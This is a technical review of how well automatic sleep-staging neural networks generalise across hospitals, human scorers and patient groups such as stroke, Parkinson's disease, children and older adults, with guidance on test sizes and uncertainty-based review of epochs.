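Until about 2021, most staging networks accepted only the channels they had trained on, so a hospital with a different set couldn't run them. RobustSleepNet accepts any number of channels in any order, using an attention layer to weight and combine those available. When Guillot and Thorey kept only the EEG and EOG, its F1 fell by about 1% on average. With a single EEG channel, it fell by about 5%, though the drop was about 10% on MESA and MrOS.

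U-Sleep, from the same year, is less flexible because it always takes one EEG and one EOG channel. *AnySleep* (Grieger, Raskob and colleagues, 2026) reports that swapping the two inputs lowered U-Sleep's macro-F1 by 0.16 to 0.20. Replacing the EOG with a second EEG channel lowered it less, probably because EEG electrodes near the front of the head also record some eye movement.

The AnySleep network keeps most of U-Sleep's design but adds attention layers at 13 depths to combine whatever channels are present. Its macro-F1 was between 0.73 and 0.76 with any two channels in any order, and 0.71 with a single channel from the back of the head. It reached 0.77 with six EEG channels and one EOG channel.

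Clinics are more likely to swap channels by accident than on purpose, for instance when their recording system exports them in an unexpected order. Running the software on two or three nights of recordings and looking at the hypnograms should reveal a mistake this large before anyone spends weeks scoring a test set.

### Training on 17 datasets, testing on seven

Dei Rossi and colleagues ran the largest external test of open staging models so far. They retrained U-Sleep, DeepResNet and SleepTransformer on about 220,000 hours of recordings from 17 datasets in the National Sleep Research Resource, a US archive. The people recorded ranged from children with enlarged tonsils to women in their eighties. All three models used the same training procedure and the same patient split, and each had versions that read EEG, EOG or both.

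Left to chance, the largest dataset would have dominated the training, since the Sleep Heart Health Study holds 31% of the recordings. To prevent this, half of the draws chose a dataset with equal odds and the other half chose by size. The chance of drawing from that study was therefore about

0.5 × 1/17 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.18

while the smallest dataset, with 78 recordings, had a chance of about 3% instead of 0.3%.

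SOMNUS, the ensemble of all these versions, had a higher median macro-F1 than an individual model in 94.9% of comparisons. Combining the designs helps partly because they fail on different data. Against the human consensus on DOD-H, the combined SleepTransformer versions reached a kappa of 0.88 and the combined U-Sleep versions 0.86. On DOD-O, U-Sleep reached 0.85 but SleepTransformer fell to 0.75, so the best design on one dataset was the worst on the other.

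Averaged over datasets, SOMNUS had a macro-F1 of 77.5% on new patients from the 17 datasets used in its training and 76.2% on seven other datasets. The table gives results for each of those seven, with the spread across nights. The last column shows results for a SleepTransformer that used only EEG and was trained only on the Sleep Heart Health Study.

| Unfamiliar dataset | Nights | SOMNUS, macro-F1 (%) | Trained on one dataset, macro-F1 (%) |
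|---|---|---|---|
| Bern registry | 8,410 | 71.6 ± 11.2 | 61.5 |
| PhysioNet 2018 challenge | 994 | 69.4 ± 9.7 | 62.1 |
| DCSM (Danish Centre for Sleep Medicine) | 255 | 80.3 ± 8.3 | 61.1 |
| Sleep-EDF, main part | 153 | 74.0 ± 8.1 | 55.1 |
| DOD-O | 55 | 79.2 ± 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Sleep-EDF, sleeping-pill study | 44 | 75.6 ± 7.6 | 61.2 |
| DOD-H | 25 | 83.6 ± 6.6 | 43.2 |
| Average of the seven | | 76.2 | 50.4 |

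The 1.3-point gap between familiar and unfamiliar data understates the problem. The average gives 25 healthy volunteers the same weight as 8,410 patients in Bern. Weighting the datasets by size instead gives about 77% on familiar data and 71.7% on unfamiliar data. The main part of Sleep-EDF, as the previous section found, and DCSM, where SOMNUS also has an F1 of 98% for wake, both seem to include many hours of easy daytime wake. On DCSM, a version of SOMNUS that reads only EOG had a kappa of 0.86, while *Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026) reported an average kappa of 0.60 for a different pretrained network. Different models are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the two tests probably didn't cover the same hours.

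### The model that trained on one dataset

The single-dataset model did reasonably well on the dataset it was trained on, the Sleep Heart Health Study, with a macro-F1 of 71.0%. It averaged 50.4% on the other datasets, partly because of very low scores on the two Dreem datasets. On the other five, it averaged 60.2%. It also did badly on two collections of children's recordings from the American archive (41.8% and 46.4%), which is unsurprising because its training data included nobody under 40. The comparison with SOMNUS isn't like for like, since SOMNUS is a large ensemble and the single-dataset model is a single EEG model, but the 26-point gap is too large for that to explain.

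On DOD-O, the model matched the human scoring on 17% of epochs, and its kappa was slightly below zero. Even a weak network would do better than that, so something about the input was probably wrong for it. The training data can't fully explain the failure, because Guillot and Thorey trained their much smaller network on 250 nights from the Sleep Heart Health Study, and it reached 98% of the local network's score on DOD-O.

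One possible cause is filtering. The Dreem recordings contain almost nothing above 18 Hz, and SleepTransformer takes the strength of each frequency band as input, so many of its inputs would have had values that never occurred in training. RobustSleepNet also works from frequency bands, but it rescales each band within each stretch of the recording, which removes such a constant difference. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. If it is right, a network that performs very poorly at a new hospital may need a different way of preparing the signal rather than more training data.

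Training on more varied data still helps. Dei Rossi and colleagues found that SOMNUS did better on five of seven unfamiliar datasets than a version trained without six of its data sources. *Fully-automated sleep staging* reports that its pretrained network had an average kappa of 0.60 on DCSM, which rose to 0.64 after fine-tuning on recordings from other centers to improve staging in Parkinson's disease and related disorders. The network can't have learned the DCSM scorers' habits from those recordings, so it must have become better at staging in general.

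### What an unfamiliar hospital costs on average

The best way to estimate how much a model's score drops on an unfamiliar dataset is to compare it, on the same nights, with a model that has trained on that dataset. The published U-Sleep had trained on part of four datasets that were new to SOMNUS. SOMNUS was six points of pooled macro-F1 behind U-Sleep on PhysioNet and four behind on the main part of Sleep-EDF, but one ahead on DCSM and two ahead on the sleeping-pill study. On average, it was just under two points behind. On the nine datasets that both had trained on, SOMNUS was ahead by about 1.4 points, so unfamiliarity seems to have lowered its score by about three points.

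Other work gives similar figures. Grieger and colleagues trained AnySleep on 13 datasets and tested it on 346 recordings from eight others. They retrained U-Sleep in the same way for comparison.

| Network | Familiar datasets, macro-F1 | Unfamiliar datasets, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AnySleep | 0.812 | 0.777 |
| U-Sleep, retrained | 0.799 | 0.768 |

Both lost three to four points, although the datasets in the two columns contain different patients and may differ in difficulty. AnySleep's scores on the unfamiliar datasets ranged from 0.74 to 0.83. One of the lowest was for the 25 Dublin patients, on whom the networks of Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman had failed after the cleaning step. Grieger and colleagues say their figures come from past recordings and the network still needs to be tested in routine clinical work.

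A loss of three points is smaller than the differences between human scorers, and it is a great improvement on the results from 2021. But a clinic is interested in one hospital, and individual hospitals vary much more than that. SOMNUS's averages on the seven unfamiliar datasets have a standard deviation of 5.1 points. If those seven were a random sample of hospitals, the average at an eighth would have a 95% chance of falling within

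76.2 ± 2.45 × 5.1 × √(1 + 1/7) = 76.2 ± 13.3

or between about 63% and 90%. (The 2.45 replaces the usual 1.96 because there are only seven datasets.) The true range may be a little narrower or wider, since nobody drew these datasets at random, but a good average over several hospitals clearly doesn't remove the need for a local test.

### The worst tenth of nights

Patients within a hospital vary even more than hospitals do. In Bern, the standard deviation across nights was 11.2 points. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a tenth of the nights would fall below

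71.6 − 1.28 × 11.2 = 57.3

which is about 840 of the 8,410 recordings. The real cut-off may be lower, because scores of this kind usually have a longer tail on the bad side. The same calculation for healthy volunteers in DOD-H gives 75%.

Ensembling hardly narrows the spread in scores. In Bern, the standard deviation was 11.6 points for the version of SOMNUS that reads only EOG and 11.2 for the full ensemble. The spread was also large on a dataset that SOMNUS had trained on, which includes patients with narcolepsy. The average there was the lowest in the study, at 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Low scores on some nights therefore probably have more to do with the patients than with the hospital.

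An external test should report the average score and, for the worst tenth of nights, the cutoff score, the errors in TST, and the number of nights that changed apnea severity class. The errors in minutes matter because a low macro-F1 can have a harmless cause. If a patient has only four epochs of N3, the F1 for that stage can be near zero, which lowers the macro-F1 by almost 20 points but changes the report by two minutes. On another night with the same macro-F1, the software may have scored an hour of quiet wakefulness as sleep. Someone also needs to look at the recordings, because a loose electrode and brain waves the software can't interpret need different remedies.

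A small test gives only a rough estimate of how poorly a model performs on its worst nights. In a test of 50 nights, the worst tenth is five nights, and the true cut-off for that group could plausibly lie anywhere between the lowest score and the tenth lowest. A clinic with 50 nights can still review its five worst to look for what went wrong.

### Model error or local scoring?

In an external test, software trained on one group's sleep scoring is compared with the scoring of another group. If the new hospital's technologists score more N3 than most, the software will score lower there even if a neutral panel would agree with it. Some of the published drops in performance may therefore reflect differences between scorers rather than software errors.

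Differences between human scorers can change a model's measured performance as much as a move to an unseen hospital does. Guillot and Thorey tested one version of RobustSleepNet on the same 55 nights of DOD-O against each of five scorers. Its macro-F1 was 79.0% against one scorer, 68.9% against another and 79.7% against the consensus. On DOD-H, macro-F1 ranged from 71.6% to 81.2% against individual scorers and was 84.6% against the consensus. If either hospital had supplied labels from only its least typical scorer, the network would have appeared to lose about ten points.

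SOMNUS's six-point deficit on PhysioNet is open to the same doubt, because U-Sleep had trained on PhysioNet recordings and could have learned the habits of the people who scored them. In Bern, SOMNUS scored an estimated 23 minutes less N3 than the experts for a 50-year-old woman without apnea or leg movements. The experts there may score N3 generously, or SOMNUS may fail to recognize slow waves in signals from Bern's equipment.

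Rescoring a sample of nights can separate them. The validator draws about 20 nights at random from the external test and has two experienced scorers from other centers stage them, without showing them the local scoring or the software's. That takes 20 to 40 hours of work in all. The validator then calculates three kappas on the same nights. These invented results show how to read them:

| Software and local scorers | Software and outside scorers | Local and outside scorers | Likely explanation |
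|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.63 | Local scoring habits |
| 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.76 | Model error |
| 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | Nights that are hard for everyone |

Real results will be less clear, and 20 nights can reveal only large differences. Stage totals help distinguish scoring habits from signal problems, because a scoring habit usually shifts them in the same direction on most nights, such as by adding 20 minutes of N3, while errors caused by a bad signal cluster in a few patients.

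The nights to be rescored must be a random sample, not just the worst ones. The worst nights are those on which the software and the local scorers disagreed most, partly because of chance or a local scorer's slip. The software will therefore agree better with almost any new scorer on those nights, and the validator may wrongly blame the local technologists. Rescoring the worst nights is still useful for finding out what happened on each one, but the table should not include kappas from nights chosen this way.

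If local scoring habits explain most of the gap, the clinic has to decide whose scoring it wants. Fine-tuning the software on the clinic's own scored nights would bring the reports closer to what its doctors are used to, but it would also build those habits into the software. When Guillot and Thorey trained on DOD-O using one scorer's labels at a time, the average macro-F1 on the other seven datasets ranged from 57.7% to 65.3%, compared with 66.2% for the consensus labels. A clinic that shares patients with other hospitals, or compares recordings from before and after a referral, may do better to leave the software unchanged and retrain its technologists.

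## Testing across ages and illnesses

SOMNUS's low scores on some nights were probably due more to the patients than to the hospitals. Dei Rossi and colleagues point out that the staging rules suit healthy young adults best, and both age and illness change the signals that the rules rely on. Software that does well at an unfamiliar hospital can therefore still do badly on some of its patients.

An overall average easily hides poor agreement in a small group of patients. Suppose a clinic tests 100 patients drawn at random and five of them have Parkinson's disease. A kappa of 0.59 in those five and 0.75 in the other 95 gives an average of 0.74, which would raise no concern. Both kappas come from a study of patients at a Danish clinic, described below.

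### What age and illness do to the signals

Most stage definitions depend on one or two visible marks, and each mark can weaken or disappear. The first four rows below come from the review of earlier work in *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder*. The last column lists the mistakes one would expect from the rules, though nobody has measured all of them separately.

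| Change in the signal | Who has it | Rule that depends on it | Expected mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking brain waves slow down | Parkinson's disease | Wake needs alpha rhythm (8–13 Hz) in over half the epoch | Quiet wake scored as N1 |
| Spindles weaken or disappear | Parkinson's disease | A spindle or K complex marks the start of N2 | N2 scored as N1 |
| Rapid eye movements become rare or odd | Parkinson's disease | Rapid eye movements identify REM | REM missed or found late |
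| Chin muscles stay active during REM | REM sleep behavior disorder | REM needs very low chin tone | REM scored as wake or N1 |
| Slow waves get smaller | Older people | N3 needs waves over 75 microvolts in 20% of the epoch | N3 scored as N2 |
| Sleep breaks up into short runs | Stroke, sleep apnea | Neighboring epochs settle the doubtful ones | Brief awakenings missed |

Children have more deep sleep than adults and stronger brain waves in most frequency bands, the opposite of the pattern in older people. *Automatic sleep staging for the young and the old* (Baumert, Hartmann and Phan, 2023) reports human scoring of 7,777 recordings, in which N3 (deep sleep) made up 32% of sleep in children averaging seven years old, 14% in adults and 13% in people aged 75 and over.

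U-Sleep and SOMNUS don't use the chin signal, so the missing muscle relaxation in REM sleep behavior disorder can't mislead them directly. But people with the disorder also move when they act out their dreams, and movement leaves artifacts in the EEG and EOG that healthy people produce almost only while awake. An earlier program, a random forest, matched the human scorer on 84% of REM sleep in healthy older people but only 42% in people with the disorder.

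Human scorers also have trouble with these recordings. In the largest study of Parkinson's patients, two scorers agreed at a kappa of about 0.61, compared with about 0.76 in healthy adults. Specialists have proposed adapted rules for these patients, and a clinic that uses them will score differently from one that doesn't. Low agreement between the software and the reference scoring in a patient group may therefore reflect the reference as much as the software, so a second human scorer is needed more for these recordings than for any others.

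### A stroke test with three numbers

In *AI GENERALISATION GAP IN COMORBID SLEEP DISORDER STAGING*, Bose, Maiti and colleagues (2026) introduced iSLEEPS, a dataset of recordings from 100 people with ischemic stroke (a blocked blood vessel in the brain) at a hospital in Bangalore. The patients' average age was 50.5, 77 were men, and 61% had moderate or severe sleep apnea. The team trained a network that processes nine epochs from one EEG channel at a time, first on typical sleepers and then on stroke patients.

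| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sleepers | Typical sleepers | 87.8% | 81.9% |
| Stroke patients | Stroke patients | 74.7% | 67.7% |
| Typical sleepers | Stroke patients | 55.1% | 51.9% |

The team selected the 329 typical sleepers from the Sleep Heart Health Study. For the first two rows, they used cross-validation with 5 folds for the typical sleepers and 10 for the stroke patients. They probably split by person throughout, since they used 20 folds for a dataset of 20 people.

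The total loss of almost 33 points has two parts. The first is the 13-point drop from 87.8% to 74.7%. Here the network trained on the same kind of patient it was tested on, so unfamiliarity can't be the cause. Stroke patients' recordings are harder to score, and their reference scoring is probably less consistent. The network also had less to learn from, with about 90 patients per fold compared with about 263 typical sleepers. Bose and colleagues don't report a second human scoring, so we can't tell how much of the 13 points a human scorer would also lose.

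The second part, the 20 points between 74.7% and 55.1%, is the loss from transfer. The test patients and their reference scoring are the same in both rows, and only the training data changed. The loss can't be attributed to stroke alone, because the hospital, amplifiers and technologists also changed, and the Sleep Heart Health Study was scored under the 1968 manual. The training group was also selected for typical sleep, so its recordings included little of the severe apnea that many of the stroke patients had.

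Moving to a new hospital could explain much of the 20 points or hardly any, depending on the network's design. Of the two networks trained only on the Sleep Heart Health Study and tested on data without stroke patients, SleepTransformer lost about 11 points of macro-F1 on most unfamiliar datasets, while RobustSleepNet lost almost nothing on apnea patients from Stanford. To separate the effect of stroke from that of the hospital, the team would need recordings from Bangalore patients without a stroke, made on the same equipment and scored by the same people. If the network trained on typical sleepers also scored 55% on them, stroke would explain little of the 20 points.

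Training on stroke patients recovered only part of the lost performance. F1 was still 71% for REM, compared with 89% in typical sleepers, and 33% for N1, compared with 54%. For a clinic that looks for REM sleep behavior disorder or narcolepsy after a stroke, the REM figure matters more than the overall accuracy.

Bose and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence that stroke itself is responsible, but both are weaker than they look. One comes from heatmaps of the parts of the EEG that most influenced the network. Clinicians judged that the network often relied on irrelevant parts in stroke patients. Of the two example epochs in the paper, however, the network scored one correctly while relying on irrelevant parts and the other incorrectly while relying on more relevant ones. A clinic therefore can't use the heatmaps to decide which epochs to distrust.

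The team also compared the patients' hypnograms with those of healthy people in Sleep-EDF. When stroke patients left N2, they woke up 35% of the time, compared with 16% for the healthy group. The average length of a run in one stage separated the two groups perfectly. That probably reflects real fragmentation, but such a perfect separation is also suspicious because different technologists scored the two datasets under different manuals. Marking every brief awakening shortens the runs in any patient.

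Other researchers can now use iSLEEPS, but they haven't all used the same patients. *MM-Net* (2026) includes 99 of the 100 recordings, and Alhazmi kept the 95 that had all five channels his network needs. Comparing two accuracies on iSLEEPS therefore requires checking which recordings each study used. The exclusions also matter for a clinic, because a patient whose recording a researcher would leave out still needs a report.

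### Parkinson's disease and REM sleep behavior disorder

Unlike the stroke study, the Parkinson's study (August 2026) included control patients from the same clinics and tested the model on recordings from a clinic that supplied no training data. A Danish and German team first trained U-Sleep on 19,236 general recordings. They left out recordings from the Danish Center for Sleep Medicine (DCSM), which the published U-Sleep had used, so that it could serve as the unseen clinic. They then fine-tuned the model on patients from Aarhus and from Cologne and Bonn, and tested it on held-out people using ten-fold cross-validation.

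| Test recordings | Average kappa before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| General test data | 0.82 | |
| Aarhus and Cologne-Bonn, 339 people | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| DCSM, 204 people, unseen clinic | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The 339 people were 112 with Parkinson's disease, 138 with isolated REM sleep behavior disorder (the disorder without a diagnosed brain disease) and 89 controls. The model did about as badly on the controls as on the patients, and the only significant difference before fine-tuning was between two of the patient groups. Most of the controls had joined through a screening program for REM sleep behavior disorder. Their median age was 62 in Cologne-Bonn and 70 in Aarhus, and on average they had more sleep apnea than the patients. Much of the fall from 0.82 to 0.66 therefore probably comes from age, apnea and unfamiliar hospitals, and a comparison with general test data can't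 separate these effects from that of Parkinson's disease.

At DCSM, the unseen clinic, the groups did differ after fine-tuning. These are medians, so they run higher than the averages above (the median for the whole clinic rose from 0.64 to 0.69):

| Group at DCSM | Patients | Median age | Median kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls from the sleep clinic | 87 | 52 | 0.75 |
| Isolated REM sleep behavior disorder | 36 | 65 | 0.65 |
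| Parkinson's with the REM disorder | 51 | 67 for both Parkinson's groups | 0.64 |
| Parkinson's without the REM disorder | 30 | | 0.59 |

These controls were about 15 years younger than the Parkinson's patients. In the Aarhus and Cologne-Bonn data, kappa fell by about 0.003 for each year of age, so 15 years would account for about 0.045 of the 0.16 gap between the first and last rows. The remaining 0.11 or so may come from the disease, which was more advanced in some DCSM patients, or from how the clinic's staff score such patients. The estimate is rough because the age effect comes from other hospitals, but it shows why a control group needs to match the patients in age.

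Fine-tuning raised kappa by 0.08 at the hospitals that supplied the training patients and by 0.04 at the one that didn't, so about half of the gain seems to carry over to a new clinic. Further fine-tuning on DCSM's own recordings raised the median only from 0.69 to 0.70, which could easily be chance. A clinic with a few dozen Parkinson's patients should probably use their recordings to test a model already trained on other Parkinson's patients, since training on its own patients would add little.

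The REM sleep results are the most useful for diagnosis. In the Aarhus and Cologne-Bonn patients, fine-tuning raised the F1 for REM from 0.80 to 0.87, and the model scored people with isolated REM sleep behavior disorder about as well as controls. The older random forest had failed on these patients. Ignoring REM epochs the model scored with low confidence raises precision further. Without video, the team couldn't check whether the model still misses epochs in which patients act out their dreams.

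Total sleep time averaged 397 minutes with the fine-tuned model and 396 with the human scorers. But the model scored fewer stage changes than the humans did, 128 compared with 146, and before fine-tuning it scored only 108. It also started REM periods about half an epoch early and ended them late, which made them about half a minute longer. These errors are small for a sleep report but could matter in patients whose main complaint is broken sleep.

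The team excluded recordings with under three hours of sleep, too many unscored epochs or long flat signals, which removed 31 of about 584. That is reasonable for research, but a clinic also has to assess patients who sleep for only two and a half hours. Its own test should include such nights unless the intended use excludes them.

### Rescoring the nights that went badly

The team had a second person score 31 recordings, without seeing the first scoring or the model's, to learn whether the model or the original scoring was to blame for low agreement between them. They chose 21 recordings on which the model and the original scorer had a kappa below 0.6, and ten on which it was above 0.6. Across all 31, kappa was 0.54 between the two humans, 0.59 between the original scorer and the model, and 0.58 between the new scorer and the model.

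It would be a mistake to use 0.54 as the human baseline for Parkinson's disease, because two thirds of the nights were chosen for being difficult. The selection also makes the model seem to agree better with the new scorer than with the original one, as it does whenever a team rescores its worst nights. The results for the two sets of nights show more than the average does:

| Pair | Kappa, 21 poor nights | Kappa, 10 other nights | N3 F1, poor nights | N3 F1, other nights |
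|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scorer and model | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Original scorer and new scorer | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| New scorer and model | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The team concludes that the model hasn't overfitted to the original scorer, because it agreed about equally well with the new one. The overall kappa supports this, but the N3 results suggest otherwise. On N3, the model agreed much better with the original scorer than either did with the new scorer, even on the nights chosen because the model and the original scorer disagreed. The original scorer had labeled some of the data used for fine-tuning, so the model has probably learned a local way of scoring deep sleep. Both scorers' approaches to N3 may be defensible, but a hospital that adopts the model would be adopting the original scorer's approach without having chosen it.

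The team also evaluated the model on only the epochs where the two human scorers agreed. Kappa was 0.84 on the ten other nights and 0.69 on the 21 poor ones. Disagreement between humans therefore explains only some of the poor results, since on difficult nights the model also departs from stages that two people chose independently. A clinic that rescores its own worst nights should calculate this figure, because it separates debatable epochs from likely errors and requires only one extra scorer.

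### Children and older people

Baumert and colleagues trained the same network, XSleepNet2, on 1,232 children aged 4.5 to 10, on 3,757 people aged 16 to 74, on 2,788 people aged 75 and over, and on all three groups together. They tested on held-out recordings, using one EEG and one EOG channel.

| Trained on | Accuracy on children | Accuracy on people of 75 and over |
|---|---|---|
| The same age group | 88.9% | 88.4% |
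| Adults aged 16 to 74 | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| All ages | 87.5% | 88.1% |

The ten points lost on children had large effects on the sleep report. The adult-trained network found only 71% of the children's wake epochs and 22% of their N1. It found 95% of their REM, partly because it scored too much REM, with a median excess of 35%. It also put the first REM period far too early, with a median error in REM latency of −72%. The manual latencies averaged 224 minutes, which suggests that the team counted from the start of the recording. Some of the latency error may therefore come from the network scoring wake before sleep onset as REM. In a clinic, such an error could produce false evidence of narcolepsy in a child.

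The median error in total sleep time (TST) was only 1.9%, which gave hardly any warning. A clinic that checked only TST and the apnea-hypopnea index (AHI) would have approved this network for use in children.

It is unclear how much of the ten-point difference is due to age, because almost all of the children (1,214 of 1,232) came from a single trial of tonsil surgery, and none of the adults did. The adult-trained network was therefore tested on a new study as well as a new age group, while the child-trained network had been trained on data from the same equipment and scorers. The older people came mostly from the same studies as the adults, which may partly explain why the adult-trained network did so well on them. The adults also had an average age of 57, so training only on people in their twenties might give a worse result.

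In people of 75 and over, every version of the network found only about 60 to 65% of the N3 epochs, compared with 87 to 92% in children. For half of the older patients, the error in N3 fell outside a range from roughly −60% to +20%. Some individual nights had errors of more than 100% in some sleep measures, whatever data the network had trained on. Baumert and colleagues conclude that training on all ages works better than building a model for each age group, and their averages support this. They also conclude that the errors on individual nights, which the averages don't reveal, raise serious doubts about unsupervised use.

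The study didn't include toddlers or anyone between 10 and 16, so it provides no evidence for those ages. *Validation of the Somnolyzer 24×7 automatic scoring system in children* (Boira, Esteban and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial software on 75 children aged 3 to 15. Children are also too broad a group for a single score. SOMNUS had a macro-F1 of 84% on the tonsil-surgery trial, but 76% on another dataset of children who were on average only two years older.

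### Measuring several effects at once in Bern

Testing one group at a time can't separate age from apnea, because older patients have more of it. For 6,633 recordings from the Bern registry, Dei Rossi and colleagues instead fitted a regression that estimates the effect of age, sex, AHI and leg movements together. Each error is SOMNUS's value minus the experts'. The first row below is the baseline patient from the earlier comparison with Bern's experts, and the other rows add the estimated effects of apnea, sex and leg movements:

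| Patient aged 50 | Macro-F1 | TST error (min) | N1 error (min) | N3 error (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, AHI 0, no leg movements | 75% | −9 | −28 | −23 |
| Woman, AHI 30, no leg movements | 73% | −15 | −45 | −21 |
| Man, AHI 30, no leg movements | 71% | −16 | −47 | −16 |
| Man, AHI 30, 30 leg movements an hour | 70% | −18 | −52 | −15 |

Apnea affects scoring more than sex or leg movements do. Its effect is largest for N1, presumably because broken sleep contains more N1 to miss. The N3 error is smaller in the men because men, like people with severe apnea, usually have less deep sleep for the software to score wrongly. The regression puts the F1 for N3 slightly lower in men than in women, so the smaller error does not reflect better staging.

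The TST error can change a diagnosis. Suppose the earlier patient with 98 breathing events and an AHI of 14.7 is a 50-year-old woman. Her average TST error is −12 minutes, so if the events stay the same, on an average night the software would report an AHI of 98 × 60 ÷ 388 = 15.2 and misclassify her apnea as moderate instead of mild. Part of the error may come from the hospital's own scoring habits, but the clinic's reports would change either way.

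Macro-F1 was lower in young children and older adults than at ages in between, although the training data included about 6,000 recordings of children and adolescents. The software scored too little wake after sleep onset in children and too much in older adults. Averaging several networks didn't remove these tendencies, and no design had the smallest errors on every measure.

Together, these factors explain little of the difference between patients. Macro-F1 varies by five points across the table, while its standard deviation across nights in Bern was 11 points. A clinic can't identify its unreliable nights from age, sex and AHI alone, so it needs subgroup tests to find systematic errors and another way to flag individual nights.

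### Choosing the groups and their controls

The intended-use statement and the hazard table determine which groups to test. A clinic that uses the software only for adults with suspected apnea might test it on people over 65, people with an AHI above 30, and patients with Parkinson's disease or a past stroke. A clinic that also assesses narcolepsy needs to include patients with narcolepsy, because an error in scoring their early REM sleep can change the diagnosis.

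It's better to choose three or four groups in advance than to search through ten afterwards. If none of the ten groups differs from everyone else, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. Crossing the categories also quickly increases the number of patients needed. Three age bands, two sexes and three levels of apnea make 18 combinations, which would take 540 nights at 30 patients each. A regression like the one from Bern needs far fewer patients because it uses all of them to estimate every effect, though it assumes that the effects add up.

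Each patient group needs controls from the same clinic, recorded on the same equipment and scored by the same people, with similar ages and AHIs. The stroke study had no such controls, and DCSM's controls were 15 years too young. *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database* (2026) treats the recording system and age as confounds for sleep-disorder classifiers, and they confound staging tests for the same reason.

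### How many patients each group needs

The number depends on how much kappa varies between patients and how precisely the clinic wants to know the average:

patients = (1.96 × SD ÷ margin)²

In the Parkinson's study, the standard deviation of kappa across nights was 0.09 to 0.10 at the hospitals that supplied training data. At the unseen clinic, the mean kappa was well below the median, which suggests that some nights scored very poorly and that the spread was larger. A standard deviation of 0.15 is therefore safer for planning sample size. Estimating mean kappa to within 0.05 on either side, with 95% confidence, then requires (1.96 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 35 patients.

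Finding a difference between a group and its controls takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, each group needs about

16 × (SD ÷ difference)²

patients. That is 36 per group for a difference of 0.10 and 144 for a difference of 0.05. Few clinics have 144 Parkinson's patients to spare, so "no significant difference" in a small group usually means that the test was too small to find one.

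The next table shows what can be learned from groups of different sizes. The third column gives the uncertainty of each Bland-Altman limit, assuming that TST errors have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, as in the earlier example. The last column gives the highest true rate of serious errors, such as a two-class jump in apnea severity, that would still be plausible, at 95% confidence, if the software made none in the group.

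| Patients in the group | Margin on average kappa (SD 0.15) | Margin on TST limits | Serious errors could still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.09 | ±16 min | 26% |
| 30 | ±0.05 | ±9 min | 10% |
| 50 | ±0.04 | ±7 min | 6% |
| 100 | ±0.03 | ±5 min | 3% |

Thirty patients is a sensible minimum for a group that the clinic sees regularly. That gives a usable average, but even if none of the thirty has a serious scoring error, such errors could still occur in one patient in ten across the group. A technologist would therefore still need to review the group's recordings.

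A test that deliberately includes many patients from rare groups doesn't match the clinic's usual mix of patients. The validator should report results for each group separately and, if an overall figure is needed, weight the groups by their share of the clinic's patients. Otherwise, a test in which half the patients have Parkinson's will understate the software's accuracy for the clinic as a whole.

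### Groups too small to test

Some groups will take years to reach 30 patients, if they ever do. A clinic that sees 12 new narcolepsy patients a year would need two and a half years. The default is to exclude such a group from the software's intended use and have a technologist score those nights by hand. This adds little work when the group is small, and each hand-scored night can later serve as a test night if the clinic also runs the software on it and keeps the software's result out of the report.

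Several clinics can pool their patients, as long as each one also supplies controls. If one hospital provides all the narcolepsy patients and another all the controls, the comparison can't separate the effect of the illness from that of the equipment, as in the stroke study. Public collections such as iSLEEPS can help a clinic reject software that fails badly on stroke patients, but a good result there is weaker evidence, because the recordings come from another hospital and the software's maker may have trained on them.

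Testing the software on even five patients is worthwhile because it can reveal a failure, although it can't rule one out. If the software makes serious errors in three of the five, the clinic can stop there, since a true error rate of 10% would produce a result that bad less than 1% of the time. If it makes none, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, so the clinic should keep scoring by hand.

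## Marking uncertain epochs for human review

The software's stage probabilities may help a clinic predict which nights the software will stage badly, which the clinic can't do from age, sex and AHI. An accurate program can still assign high probabilities to wrong stages, so a validator has to test the probabilities as well as the stages.

### Measuring uncertainty

Take the earlier example of an epoch with probabilities of 0.05 for wake, 0.30 for N1, 0.60 for N2, 0.01 for N3 and 0.04 for REM. The simplest measure of certainty is the highest probability, 0.60, usually called the confidence. It ignores how the other 0.40 is spread. Entropy uses all five probabilities:

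entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one stage has all the probability, to 2.32 bits, when each stage has 0.2. The example epoch has 1.43 bits. An epoch with 0.60 for N2 and 0.40 for N1 has the same confidence but only 0.97 bits, while one with 0.60 for N2 and 0.10 for each of the others has the same confidence and 1.77 bits. Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, had a technologist review only the epochs above 1 bit, which is the entropy of an even split between two stages.

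Disagreement among several networks provides information that the entropy of their averaged probabilities misses. Dei Rossi and colleagues measured it with the cosine distance between the networks' lists of stage probabilities, which is 0 when two lists are the same and 1 when they have no stage in common. Suppose two networks each give N1 and N2 a probability of 0.5. Their average has an entropy of 1 bit, and the distance is 0. If one network instead gives N1 a probability of 1 and the other gives N2 a probability of 1, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but the distance is 1, and at least one network has given the wrong stage a probability of 1.

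### Predicting where human scorers disagree

Dei Rossi and colleagues tested whether these measures could predict which epochs the five human scorers of the Dreem recordings had disagreed on. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen disputed epoch gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Measure | Healthy sleepers | Apnea patients |
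|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.814 | 0.751 |
| Distance between networks | 0.808 | 0.816 |
| Both | 0.823 | 0.828 |

Entropy rose most within a minute of a stage change, where human scorers often disagree about the exact epoch in which the change occurs. Away from stage changes, the distance between the networks' predictions was a better sign of disagreement between scorers than entropy was, especially in the apnea patients.

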